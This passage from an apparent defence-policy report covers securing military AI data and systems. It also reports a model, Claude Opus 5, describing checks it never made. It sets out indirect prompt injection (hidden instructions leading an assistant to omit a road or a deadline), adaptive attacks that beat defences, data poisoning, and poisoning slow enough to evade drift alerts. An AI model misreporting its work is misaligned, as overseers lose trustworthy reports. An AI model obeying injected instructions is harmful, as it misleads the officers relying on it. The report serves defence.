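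Rules can also control how data moves between stores. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (2025) describes a scheme in which each store has a list of the kinds of data it may receive. Data can flow from one store to another only if the receiving store's list includes everything on the sending store's list. For example, if the quarantine store may receive checked and unchecked pictures but the training store may receive only checked ones, data can flow from the training store to quarantine but not the other way. A reviewer who clears a picture has to move it into the training store through a separate, approved step.

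Separation of duties means that no one person can complete a sensitive change. The annotator who relabels an ambulance cannot approve the new label, and the server's administrator has neither the annotator's key nor the approver's. A different team keeps the test set, so an intruder who corrupts the training labels cannot also adjust the tests to match. Two people who collude can still get around these controls.

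Another drawback is what Kostopoulos calls "distributed responsibility", in which so many people share a decision that nobody can be held to account for it. If a label needs three signatures, each signer may assume that the other two looked at the picture. The log should therefore record what each person checked.

Access control stops people from doing things they have no permission to do, but it doesn't stop an annotator who is allowed to label vehicles from labelling them wrongly. Monitoring software might detect it if he relabels 400 ambulances overnight, but probably not if he mislabels four a day.

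### NATO's security labels

Attribute-based access works only if the software can determine how sensitive each file is. NATO has two standards for this, which use "label" to mean a security label specifying who may see a picture, rather than the training label that describes what it shows.

STANAG 4774 sets the format of the security label so that computers in different countries can read it. STANAG 4778 covers how to attach the label to the file. According to NATO, the two together allow controlled access to shared data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), the entry for STANAG 4778, says consistent binding is necessary for trust between partners who share information, and it allows for bindings of different strengths.

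If the security label is a text file stored beside the picture, the binding is weak because anyone with access to the folder could swap the file. In a strong binding, the software signs the label together with the picture's hash, so changing the label or the picture makes the signature fail. NATO's product catalogue lists a tool, *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, that creates and verifies such labels.

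In principle, the same method could bind the training label "military truck" to frame 120. An ally who received the frame could then check that nobody had changed the label in transit. NATO mostly describes using the method for access and search, so this would be a new use.

NATO published both standards in 2017, but adoption has been slow. In June 2026 its technology agency, NCIA, was still seeking a company to adapt and test a commercial product for a milestone called "Basic Labelling". NCIA's *Data Centric Security Milestone 1* (2026) gave 31 July as the planned date for awarding the contract.

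### What inspectors have found

The Pentagon inspector general's 2020 audit is the most detailed public inspection of how armed forces protect AI data. The auditors visited projects in four military services and at two contractors and found weaknesses at all six.

| Weakness | Services (of 4) | Contractors (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems did not enforce strong passwords | 2 | 1 |
| Systems did not produce reports of user activity | 2 | 1 |
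| Idle sessions did not lock, or locked too late | 1 | 2 |
| Physical security was inadequate | 3 | 2 |
| Virus scans were incomplete | 0 | 1 |
| Scans for software vulnerabilities were inconsistent | 0 | 1 |

The missing activity reports matter most for labels, because without them an investigator would struggle to find out who had changed one. The auditors worried mainly about theft, as did some of the people they interviewed. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said his project used open-source data, and the system's administrator said they would move it to a better-protected network if the data became sensitive. That reasoning makes sense for protecting secrets but not for preventing manipulation, because a false label does as much harm on a public picture as on a secret one.

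The audit is six years old and covers only six sites. Most of the organisations agreed to correct the weaknesses. Later inspections have covered plans more than practice. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the office was overdue in producing its AI policy and a plan to carry out its AI strategy.

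The 2025 zero trust audit found that the Pentagon had met most of its legal requirements but had not finished its policies for weapon systems. Seven of the 11 implementation plans the auditors examined were complete. An internal US Army memo the same year raised concerns about access control in a new command system. The US Congress's audit office reviewed 24 of the Pentagon's business computing programmes and found that four had no zero trust plan and two had no cybersecurity strategy (GAO, 2025).

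Progress on the networks looked even slower. In February 2025, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) reported difficulties with managing identities and tagging data, which attribute-based access depends on. The zero trust deadline for ordinary computer networks is the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The Department of War's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) gives a provisional date of 2030 for operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment. In March 2026, Jeanette Duncan, the chief information officer of a Pentagon security agency, said not everybody had moved as fast as her agency, according to MeriTalk.

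Britain has had a more basic problem with finding its data. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Data Strategy for Defence* (2021) requires staff to secure data whenever they create, curate, handle, store or transmit it, much as Kostopoulos proposed. But a review of 100 defence systems found that only 25% had data that software could discover automatically, and access to data is hard to control if nobody can find it. The ministry's figures are five years old, and neither they nor the American audits measure how many training labels are wrong.

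### Honest bias and deliberate manipulation

Many wrong labels come from people who are trying to do their jobs well. Kostopoulos describes several mental shortcuts that can distort a dataset:

- Data scientists who first learned about the battlefield through electronic warfare may give that kind of data too much weight (anchoring).
- An analyst may judge an escalation by whatever she heard in her latest briefing (the availability heuristic).
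- A system that reads social media may trust a claim because it went viral or attracted many likes (the bandwagon effect).

An enemy can exploit all three. For example, he can buy likes and rely on the system's existing design to complete the manipulation.

Bias and sabotage can produce the same gap in a dataset. If it has no footage of trucks at night, an intruder may have deleted that footage, or the drones may have flown only by day. The cause affects whom to investigate, but a detector trained on the dataset will miss trucks at night in either case. Some measures work against both bias and sabotage.

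| Measure | Against manipulation | Against honest bias |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and zero trust | Keeps outsiders out and limits insiders | Little effect |
| Signed log and versions | Shows who changed a label and when | Shows whose rule produced a pattern, if someone looks |
| Several labellers | Stops most lone saboteurs | Works unless they share the same wrong belief |
| Hidden tests | Catch crude sabotage | Catch misunderstandings, if the test labels are right |
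| Audits of what the dataset covers | Can reveal deleted groups of pictures | Reveal missing seasons, places and vehicles |

The NSA and its partners recommend regular audits of training data and suggest keeping a collection of a model's biased answers to guide later audits. An army should give some of this auditing to people outside the labelling team, preferably with a different military background. A logistics officer may question a label that three intelligence analysts accepted. Access controls and signatures would not have caught the error in Kostopoulos's example of an analyst who codes every instance of a certain air manoeuvre as deception, but a pilot might have.

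### Staff, delay and lost interoperability

These checks take a great deal of labour. If one label takes 20 seconds, adding two more annotators for each of 5 million frames would take about 55,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of one person's working time. If an expert needs a minute for each disputed frame, the 14% of frames that go to review would take another six or seven years. Only people with security clearances can work on classified footage, and they are harder to find.

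Triple-checking only the items labelled as sensitive classes, such as ambulances, would save most of this cost but miss an ambulance that a saboteur has labelled "military truck". The extra check would have to cover every vehicle that might be an ambulance, including most vans and trucks. Checking a random sample of everything else would cost less and still catch large-scale tampering.

Review also takes time. If pictures of newly striped trucks wait two weeks for an expert, the Russians may have changed the paint before the new model is ready. Developers could train a temporary model on provisional labels and replace it after the review, accepting more risk in the meantime. They should at least mark those labels as provisional in the log.

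Allies can have trouble sharing data when they use different security labels. Isode, which sells software based on NATO's standards, writes that those standards and a rival, ACP-240, were diverging until recently. ACP-240 comes from the Combined Communications-Electronics Board, a military body of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the first three of which are also in NATO. According to Isode, NATO and the board have now agreed to converge, starting with core labelling and access control. Until they finish, some files will need conversion, and each conversion gives someone another chance to change a label.

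Even with a common format, strict secrecy rules can restrict access to useful data. If an army merges a few secret satellite pictures into a large set of ordinary drone footage, it may have to treat the whole set as secret, which excludes uncleared annotators and some allies. Keeping the secret pictures in a separate set avoids this, but a detector trained without them may miss vehicles that appear only in those pictures.

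## Protecting every stage: data in use

Staff can spend weeks screening and labelling training data, but that work does not protect a model in service from false data that arrived seconds ago.

### What a deployed system takes in

Decision-support software takes in much more than a truck detector, which needs little besides video and position data. IAPS gives the example of a system that combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. It then shows analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and estimates of harm to civilians. An enemy could manipulate the system's inputs by writing one of those posts, without access to any of the army's computers.

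| Input | How manipulation can enter | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Live sensor feeds | A spoofed signal or a staged scene | Compare sensors and reject physically impossible readings |
| Documents fetched to answer a question | False statements or hidden instructions | Limit what the software may do after it has read them |
| Operators' corrections | A stolen login, or an operator whom the enemy has deceived | Review corrections before training on them |
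| Outputs of other AI systems | An earlier error or manipulation, passed on as fact | Pass on the original sources and the uncertainty too |

Simple input checks catch crude manipulation. Software can reject data that shows a truck travelling 40 kilometres in a minute, or a video feed that repeats the same ten seconds, but it will probably accept a position that is wrong by 300 metres.

Errors can also grow as one AI system passes its results to another. Suppose a detector reports a truck with 60% confidence. A second program summarises this as "a truck is on the road", and a third counts the truck as confirmed. An internal review of Anthropic's safety assessment of its model Claude Opus 5 raised a similar concern. Preliminary measurements suggested that the model could pass on claims from other AI agents without verifying them.

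### Hidden instructions in retrieved documents

An assistant built on a language model often fetches documents to answer a question and adds their text to the user's request. If a document contains a command, the model may follow it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

Suppose a staff officer asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's reports of truck movements. The enemy wrote one of the web pages the assistant fetches and hid an instruction in it to leave out a certain road. The officer receives a fluent summary that omits the road, even though nobody has tampered with the model or its training data.

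Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. In a database, by contrast, engineers can fix the structure of a query before they add outside data, so the data cannot act as a command. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully remove the risk, and that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

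The attack works on real products. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

A victim may also see no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which contestants usually had to make an AI agent do something harmful without any hint of it in the final answer. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about a critical deadline as read and omitted it from its summary. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real enemy usually could not do. Developers have since replaced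 many of these models.

### How well the defences hold up

Many defences look strong until an attacker adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers two prompt-based defences, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with software that rewrote its attacks after seeing which ones succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which leaves the model unchanged and uses fixed rules to block actions the agent isn't permitted to take.

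| Defence | Success of attacks written in advance | Success of adapted attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text or repeating the request | As low as 1% | Over 95% | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
| A filter that looks for injected instructions | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent's rules on actions | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and attackers differed. Progent's result comes from one small model and one handwritten type of adapted attack. Without Progent, the attacks written in advance succeeded 25.8% of the time. But Ma and colleagues also found that Progent withstood their adapting software, which makes the result more credible.

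Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic reports that a single attack from a fixed collection succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time. A stronger attacking program, trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. All of those successes came from requests that Anthropic's safety software had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the company turned on a filter that inspects incoming data, the rate fell to 12.80%, but with 200 attempts per scenario the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40. Anthropic considers these conditions far more favorable to the attacker than those of a real attack.

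Even a low attack success rate matters when many people use the same software. If 1,000 officers' assistants read the same planted page and each has an independent 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the chance that at least one follows them is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Attackers are improving as well. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that shared notes on which attacks worked. Every model tested became markedly less resistant as the attacker grew more capable. The researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround Google's own models, so the results are evidence about the models rather than the finished products.

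### Limits on what an agent may do

Since some attacks will get through, an army should decide in advance how much damage a deceived agent can do. David C recommends that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between two developers. After opening a page by an anonymous author, an assistant could still summarise the page but could not send a message, edit a target list or redirect a drone.

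The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NSA and partner agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts. It also recommends barring agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs, and having a person approve high-stakes actions.

Checking each action separately may not be enough. Kurakin and colleagues cite research showing that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together amount to a ransomware attack. Rules therefore have to cover sequences of actions too.

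The wording of a request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the document. "List the coordinates of the trucks in report 14" is safer than "read the new reports and do what they require", because software can compare each action with the specific request.

These limits reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Narisetty and colleagues cite a system called CaMeL, which completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The limits also depend on correctly marking which text is trusted. If an officer pastes an enemy's text into his own request, the software will treat that text as his own.

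Limits on an assistant's actions do not prevent bad advice, which is the larger gap for armies. An assistant that can only write can still leave a road out of a summary. Checking the output helps only if the software has something specific to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary code that searched the model's answers for secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. That code searched for known secrets, but there is no equivalent list of the roads an enemy might want to hide.

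The Australian agency and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Ranking targets is neither.

### Classifying outputs and recording their sources

The NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If an answer draws on one secret intercept and ten public posts, the whole answer is secret. An answer may need a higher classification than any of its sources, since several truck sightings that are harmless individually can together reveal a planned attack.

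Trust works in the opposite way to secrecy, because the least reliable source sets the limit. Narisetty and colleagues apply a principle from older computer security, under which a program that reads unreliable data becomes unreliable itself and may no longer authorise important actions. An answer that depends on an anonymous post deserves no more trust than the post, however secret its other sources are. The false report about the Chinese ship combined secret and public information in an official format, so readers could not easily see this limit. Each output should therefore carry separate markings for secrecy and reliability.

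Investigators also need to trace a recommendation to its sources. For a truck, the log could record the hash of the frame, the documents the software fetched, the versions of the model and dataset, and the operator's decision. The software that fetches the documents should write the log, because a model's account of its own work may be false. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Claude Opus 5, it found answers describing checks the model had never made. This finding weakens but does not destroy the case for IAPS's proposal to preserve models' written reasoning for auditors.

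Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' logs are too long and complex for users to inspect. Software can search them for warning signs instead. David C suggests looking for failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

### Telling drift from attack

A detector's accuracy can fall without any attack because of data drift, a change in the statistical properties of its input data that makes the data differ from what it was trained on. Snow on the roads or a new army camera can cause drift. The NSA and its partners warn that drift usually starts with small losses of accuracy and can grow into large ones that are hard to correct.

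According to the agencies' May 2025 guidance, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant effects.

The rule is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but it is a poor basis for ruling out an attack. Suppose a detector finds 80% of trucks in January, and its operators investigate whenever that figure drops by more than two percentage points in a week. An attacker adds a few mislabelled frames to every batch of new training data, which lowers the figure by half a point a week. After 26 weeks the detector finds only 67% of trucks, but no weekly drop has been large enough to trigger an investigation. If the operators had instead compared each result with January's and investigated any drop of more than three points, they would have done so in the seventh week.

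Such an attacker needs access for months and risks discovery with every batch. But the defender helps him, because the agencies' remedies for drift include regular retraining on the latest data, which puts his frames into the model. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because it need not change average accuracy.

The rule can also fail in the other direction. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would cause an abrupt change with no enemy involved. If an enemy repaints its trucks a few at a time, the decline will be gradual but deliberate.

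To find out where the change occurred, an army needs a signed set of test pictures from January, a copy of January's model and some new pictures whose contents staff have verified.

| Test | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|
| January's model on January's pictures | Someone or something has altered the model, the pictures or the testing software |
| The current model on January's pictures | The problem lies in the newer training data or the training process |
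| January's model on the new pictures | The battlefield or the camera has changed |

None of these tests reveals intent. If the second test points to the training data, investigators can check whether the errors are concentrated in one source, one type of vehicle or one annotator's work.

### When outputs become training data

Many systems are retrained on data from their own use. For example, a detector marks a truck, an operator confirms or rejects the detection, and the result goes into the next training set. These results need the same protection as the original training data.

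The feedback loop can do harm even when no enemy interferes. If a detector finds 70% of trucks, it misses 300 out of every 1,000, and operators who review only what it marks will not see those 300. If the software then stores every unmarked frame as "no vehicle", the next model will train on 300 false labels and learn to treat such trucks as background.

An enemy can exploit the feedback loop through honest operators, without breaking into a system, falsifying labels or forging signatures. Suppose he puts wooden trucks under a new type of netting for a month. Operators correctly reject them as decoys, and the next model learns to associate this netting with decoys. He then parks real trucks under it, and the model may reject those too.

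To weaken the loop, developers should record whether a person or a model produced each label, and should not train on unchecked machine labels. Annotators should also examine a random sample of unmarked frames, which is the only way to find the missed trucks. Corrections can stay in quarantine until a second person has reviewed them, with a cap on how many may come from one account or one stretch of road. When a discovery is urgent, as with the netting, a unit can warn others by message the same day instead of waiting for retraining.

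### Going back to an earlier version

The Australian agency and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an AI system so that operators can return to one known to behave well. They also want organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an attack.

Suppose crews discover that their detector ignores trucks with a chequered square on the roof. They should stop new corrections from entering the dataset and preserve the logs. Investigators then look for the first suspicious frame. If it arrived in March, a model from April is no safer than the current one, so the army must return to February's dataset and a model trained on it. It can do that only if it keeps old versions of both for longer than an attack is likely to stay hidden.

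To recover from an attack, staff have to replace the faulty model, find the recommendations it made, and warn the commanders who received them. If the attack came through a document, they must also delete the document from the document store and its malicious instruction from any notes the agent saved, or the restored system may read the instruction again. Staff may need to replace small models on drones' own chips by hand.

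An earlier version may also have weaknesses that its replacement had fixed. February's detector, for example, may never have been trained on striped trucks. In Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.8, the attacks deceived the older model that was supposed to make the system safer. An army should test its fallback against current attacks before relying on it, and crews should practise working without the software in case no version is safe.

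### What an operator can use in a few seconds

Operators may have little time to consult these records. In IAPS's example, a target is about to move, and the analyst asks the system for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. IAPS warns that people under such pressure check less and trust the software too much, especially when the software merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation.

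A single confidence score makes this worse. "Truck, 92%" describes how strongly the model favours that answer for the picture it received. An old picture, or one with false coordinates, can get the same score. A more useful display would keep a few facts separate:

- how old the newest picture is;
- how many independent sources support the finding, with copies of one picture counted once;
- which checks failed or could not run;
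- whether the object looks unlike anything in the training data.

A warning should make clear to the operator what is wrong. "Position not verified" suggests a next step, such as asking another drone for a location, while a yellow light or a quality score of 64 does not. A green tick for a valid signature could even do harm, because an operator may take it as proof that the truck is real.

Operators would learn to ignore all warnings if they saw too many. Jamming makes gaps in drone video common, so the software should warn only about problems that could change the decision. An unverified position matters much more for a strike than for a rough count of trucks in a region. Some failures should block the recommendation, not just trigger a warning. The Australian agency and its partners advise that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. For a strike, the software could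 withhold coordinates until a second source confirms them.

Armies should test such displays on operators before relying on them. Two groups could work through the same cases under the same time limit, one with the indicators and one without, with manipulated data hidden in some cases. The testers would count the false targets each group accepted, the real ones it rejected and the seconds it took. Operators' preferences would not reliably show which display works better, because people may feel most confident with the one that leads them to check least.

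## The case for national control of data and suppliers

The data behind a warning on an operator's screen may have passed through an ally, a satellite company, a labelling firm and the developer of a foundation model. The army cannot inspect most of what those organisations did. Under the second approach to protecting military data, the government therefore decides beforehand who may supply, hold and process them.

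The best argument for national control is that checks on data from unknown sources are weak. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council report, Sherman (2025) points out that integrity controls on data scraped from the web catch only changes made after collection. Encryption and access controls on stored data have the same limit. Screening may find a picture that was false from the start, but a capable enemy will design pictures to pass the screening he expects.

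A government can investigate a company's owners, refuse a clearance, inspect a building, withhold payment and prosecute people who lie, none of which screening software can do. These powers are useful even when nobody can tell a poisoned frame from a clean one, because they reduce the number of people who have a chance to poison the data. A labelling firm that cuts corners saves money immediately, while the army bears the loss if its truck detector fails two years later. Contract terms can shift some of that loss back to the firm, which gives it a reason to work carefully.

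| Instrument | Applied to the truck detector | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State-held dataset | The ministry keeps the frames and labels, and companies apply to use them | Whether the frames and labels were right to begin with |
| Accredited training site | Companies train only on premises that inspectors have approved | Flaws in the model that a company brings with it |
| Cleared staff | Only vetted people handle frames or draw boxes | Honest mistakes, and vetted people who change sides |
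| Ban on certain foreign models | Nobody may build the detector on a hostile state's model | Poisoned data in permitted models |
| Supplier certification | The labelling firm proves its security before it wins work | Wrong labels on a secure network |
| Incident reporting | The firm must tell the army about a break-in | Attacks that nobody notices |

### Knowing the supplier

Sherman recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", which borrows from banks' checks on their customers and from export controls. The buyer first finds out who owns a supplier, where it is incorporated and whether a foreign government could influence it. The buyer might learn that a dataset comes from a university with links to the Chinese military, or that a freelance labeller used to take part in illegal hacking.

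The buyer then checks the supplier's security through contract terms and independent audits. Sherman also lists a trial period for new suppliers, quarterly reviews and a rule that a person must approve every exception. Some specialists propose asking for an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components. To guard against poisoning, a buyer can require suppliers to attest that they filter their training data, and a government agency can require any company offering a finished model to explain how it tested for backdoors.

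Buyers have to ask these questions about the data as well as the company. Sherman gives the example of a university website that hosts test datasets. The university may have made the datasets, or it may let anyone upload files. A buyer who checks only who owns the university will learn nothing about the person who uploaded the truck pictures.

A supplier's ownership is also a poor guide to the quality of its data. Scale AI, whose contributors flooded a Google project with gibberish, is an American company and would probably have passed a check for foreign control. Sherman acknowledges that much of the supply chain is opaque and many free datasets have obscure origins, but argues that audits and monitoring can still reduce the risk. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than that a government can know what is in its data.

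### What US law requires

In the United States, some of these instruments are now law. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to set defence policy, and the act for the 2026 fiscal year became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the secretary of defence to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and governance within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, data leakage and supply chain attacks. It must also include staff training requirements, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

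The section also orders a review of the Pentagon's existing practices, with a report due to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from companies based or operating in "foreign countries of concern". It must also identify security gaps and any further powers, money or legislation the department needs.

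*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers data and suppliers in more detail. It requires a security framework for insider threats, tampering, theft and supply chain risks, and it names data poisoning as a supply chain risk. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a summary by Congress's research staff, places data poisoning under section 1512 instead, but that section's policy requirements do not use the term. Section 1513's definition of covered technology includes the data used to develop a system, so the labels on a set of drone frames should fall within it.

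The secretary must then amend the Pentagon's procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework. Its requirements should be stricter where theft or tampering could cause more harm. The strictest tier should protect the AI systems that most interest skilled attackers to a level similar to that of the government's national security systems. Where feasible, the framework should extend existing measures, including the cybersecurity certification that the Pentagon has begun to require. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI down.

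The duties apply to organisations that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. A company that labels frames directly for a Pentagon agency would probably count. The definition does not mention subcontractors, so the procurement rules will have to extend the duties to freelancers several contracts removed from the Pentagon, who may be the people labelling the frames.

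The June and August deadlines have passed. Section 1513 required an update to Congress on the framework's status, also by 16 June, but set no deadline for the framework itself. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish these documents, so the lack of a public copy would not prove that it missed a deadline. The change to the procurement rules will matter more to suppliers, because until then section 1513 places duties on the secretary, not on suppliers.

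According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1532 of the same act prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from the related company High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. The secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research or counterintelligence. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

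A ban is easier to enforce than a quality standard because an inspector only has to establish where a model came from. That still requires good records, since a developer can adapt a banned model to recognise trucks and rename it, and an army that receives only the finished detector may not be able to tell what it was built from.

### Reporting incidents

Two further proposals would require people to report problems with military AI. Neither was law in early December 2026.

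The first is section 1501 of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the House subcommittee draft of May 2026. It would require the Pentagon to set up a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or performs materially worse in real use. Near misses that could have caused significant harm would also count. A vulnerability would be an exploitable weakness in a system or a related component.

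Suppose a contractor's engineer finds that a detector ignores trucks with a chequered square on the roof. She could report this even if no crew had yet used the trick in battle. The draft protects people who report in good faith, including employees of subcontractors "at any tier", from retaliation by the department. An official would then decide whether the problem needs a response locally, from one programme or from the whole department. If it needs a department-wide response, the detector's owners would have to write a plan to correct the fault and show that their measures were in place before anyone could continue using the detector.

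That protection matters because the first person to notice a poisoned label may be a junior annotator with a strong reason to keep quiet. A central record would also let investigators link small oddities at several companies that used the same footage. But the draft specifies only "prompt" reporting, with no deadline in hours.

The House passed its version of the whole act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text. In December, twelve senators asked for the removal of provisions on cooperation with Israel (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*). The reporting programme could therefore change or disappear for reasons unrelated to AI.

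The second proposal is stricter but covers fewer companies. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026, and the Senate referred it to its armed services committee. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would apply to companies that hold or seek Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. Of these, it would cover only those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or that use a model from a company that has.

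These contractors would describe their staff vetting, access controls and supply chain security when they bid, and would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still correct. They would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of any acute national security risk, and the secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The 72 hours would run from discovery, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. A company would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding the problem to be material.

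Starting the 72-hour deadline at discovery is fair to companies, but it makes the rule less effective against poisoning. If an intruder changes truck labels in March and the company notices in October, a report filed within 72 hours reaches the army seven months after the change. The thresholds also exclude some labelling firms whose staff can alter the data directly. Enabled Intelligence's labelling contract is far above $100 million, but a labelling firm would fall outside the bill if it neither spends $1 billion on research nor uses a model from a company that does.

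| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512, fiscal 2026 | Law | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1513, fiscal 2026 | Law | Status update by 16 June 2026, none for the framework |
| Section 1501, fiscal 2027 draft | Not law | "Prompt" reports, then a yearly summary for Congress from 2027 to 2031 |
| S. 5601 | Introduced and referred to committee | 72 hours for acute risks, seven days for material vulnerabilities |

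### How Ukraine and Britain differ

Ukraine relies more on holding the data itself. Through Avengers Labs, its defence ministry decides which companies and partner countries may use its battlefield frames, and it can refuse any firm it distrusts. Companies have few other sources for such a large dataset, so the ministry has leverage over suppliers without needing a long list of contract clauses. But the ministry must also keep the labels correct, and vetting a company does not verify the accuracy of the frames that company receives.

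Britain's data strategy assigns its duties to the defence ministry's own staff. If Britain does use Ukraine's frames for target identification, it will depend on data that another government collected and labelled during a war. British rules on clearances and suppliers would not apply to the Ukrainian annotators. Britain could ask for signed hashes, the labelling handbook and a sample to relabel, but it would still be trusting an ally's controls. Almost any country that prepares for more wars than it fights will have to do the same.

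### Training models on classified data

The most ambitious form of national control is to train companies' AI models on the government's classified data. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models this way. Models such as Claude could already read classified documents to answer questions, but they did not learn from them. A US defence official told the magazine that training should make the models more accurate at certain tasks. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such a model might give better answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public.

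The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes the safeguards. Training would take place in accredited data centres, where staff would combine a copy of a company's model with the secret data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see them only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using secret data, the Pentagon planned to test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

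The main danger is that the model will reveal what it learned in training. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, warned that it might give a secret, such as the name of an agent, to military users who lack the clearance for it, according to the Greek news site myportal.gr. Software can check a user's clearance for each document an assistant fetches, but it can't check information learned in training the same way, because that information is spread through the model's weights. The army could restrict the model to people cleared for everything it learned from, but this would exclude many people who need it. It could also train a separate copy for each level of secrecy, but the copies at the lower levels would learn from less data.

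The trial on satellite images would show only whether the training is useful. To test whether the model leaks secrets from its training data, the Pentagon could plant invented ones there and have testers try to extract them.

These safeguards do more for secrecy than for integrity. An accredited building makes it harder for an outsider to alter the data during training, but the archive may already contain errors. The false report about the Chinese ship was in the standard intelligence report format, and a model trained on an archive of such reports could learn from it unless somebody removes or marks every copy. The company's model also keeps whatever it learned from the open web.

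Fetching documents is the main alternative to training on them. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS calls the choice a Catch-22, because giving a tool too much data creates a security threat and giving it too little makes it less effective. Brian Raymond, the head of the company Unstructured, says that fetching preserves strict access controls, since analysts can retrieve only what their jobs require. But fetching also exposes the tool to instructions hidden in the documents.

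Either method brings in more companies. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of infrastructure firms that let the US government use AI securely. A founder of one of these firms estimates the market at about $2 billion. Some of the firms sit between the models and the secret data, so the government has to vet them as carefully as it vets the developers.

### When a government drops a supplier

Governments can control outside models but have trouble doing without them, as the Pentagon found in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted the contract to restrict use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk.

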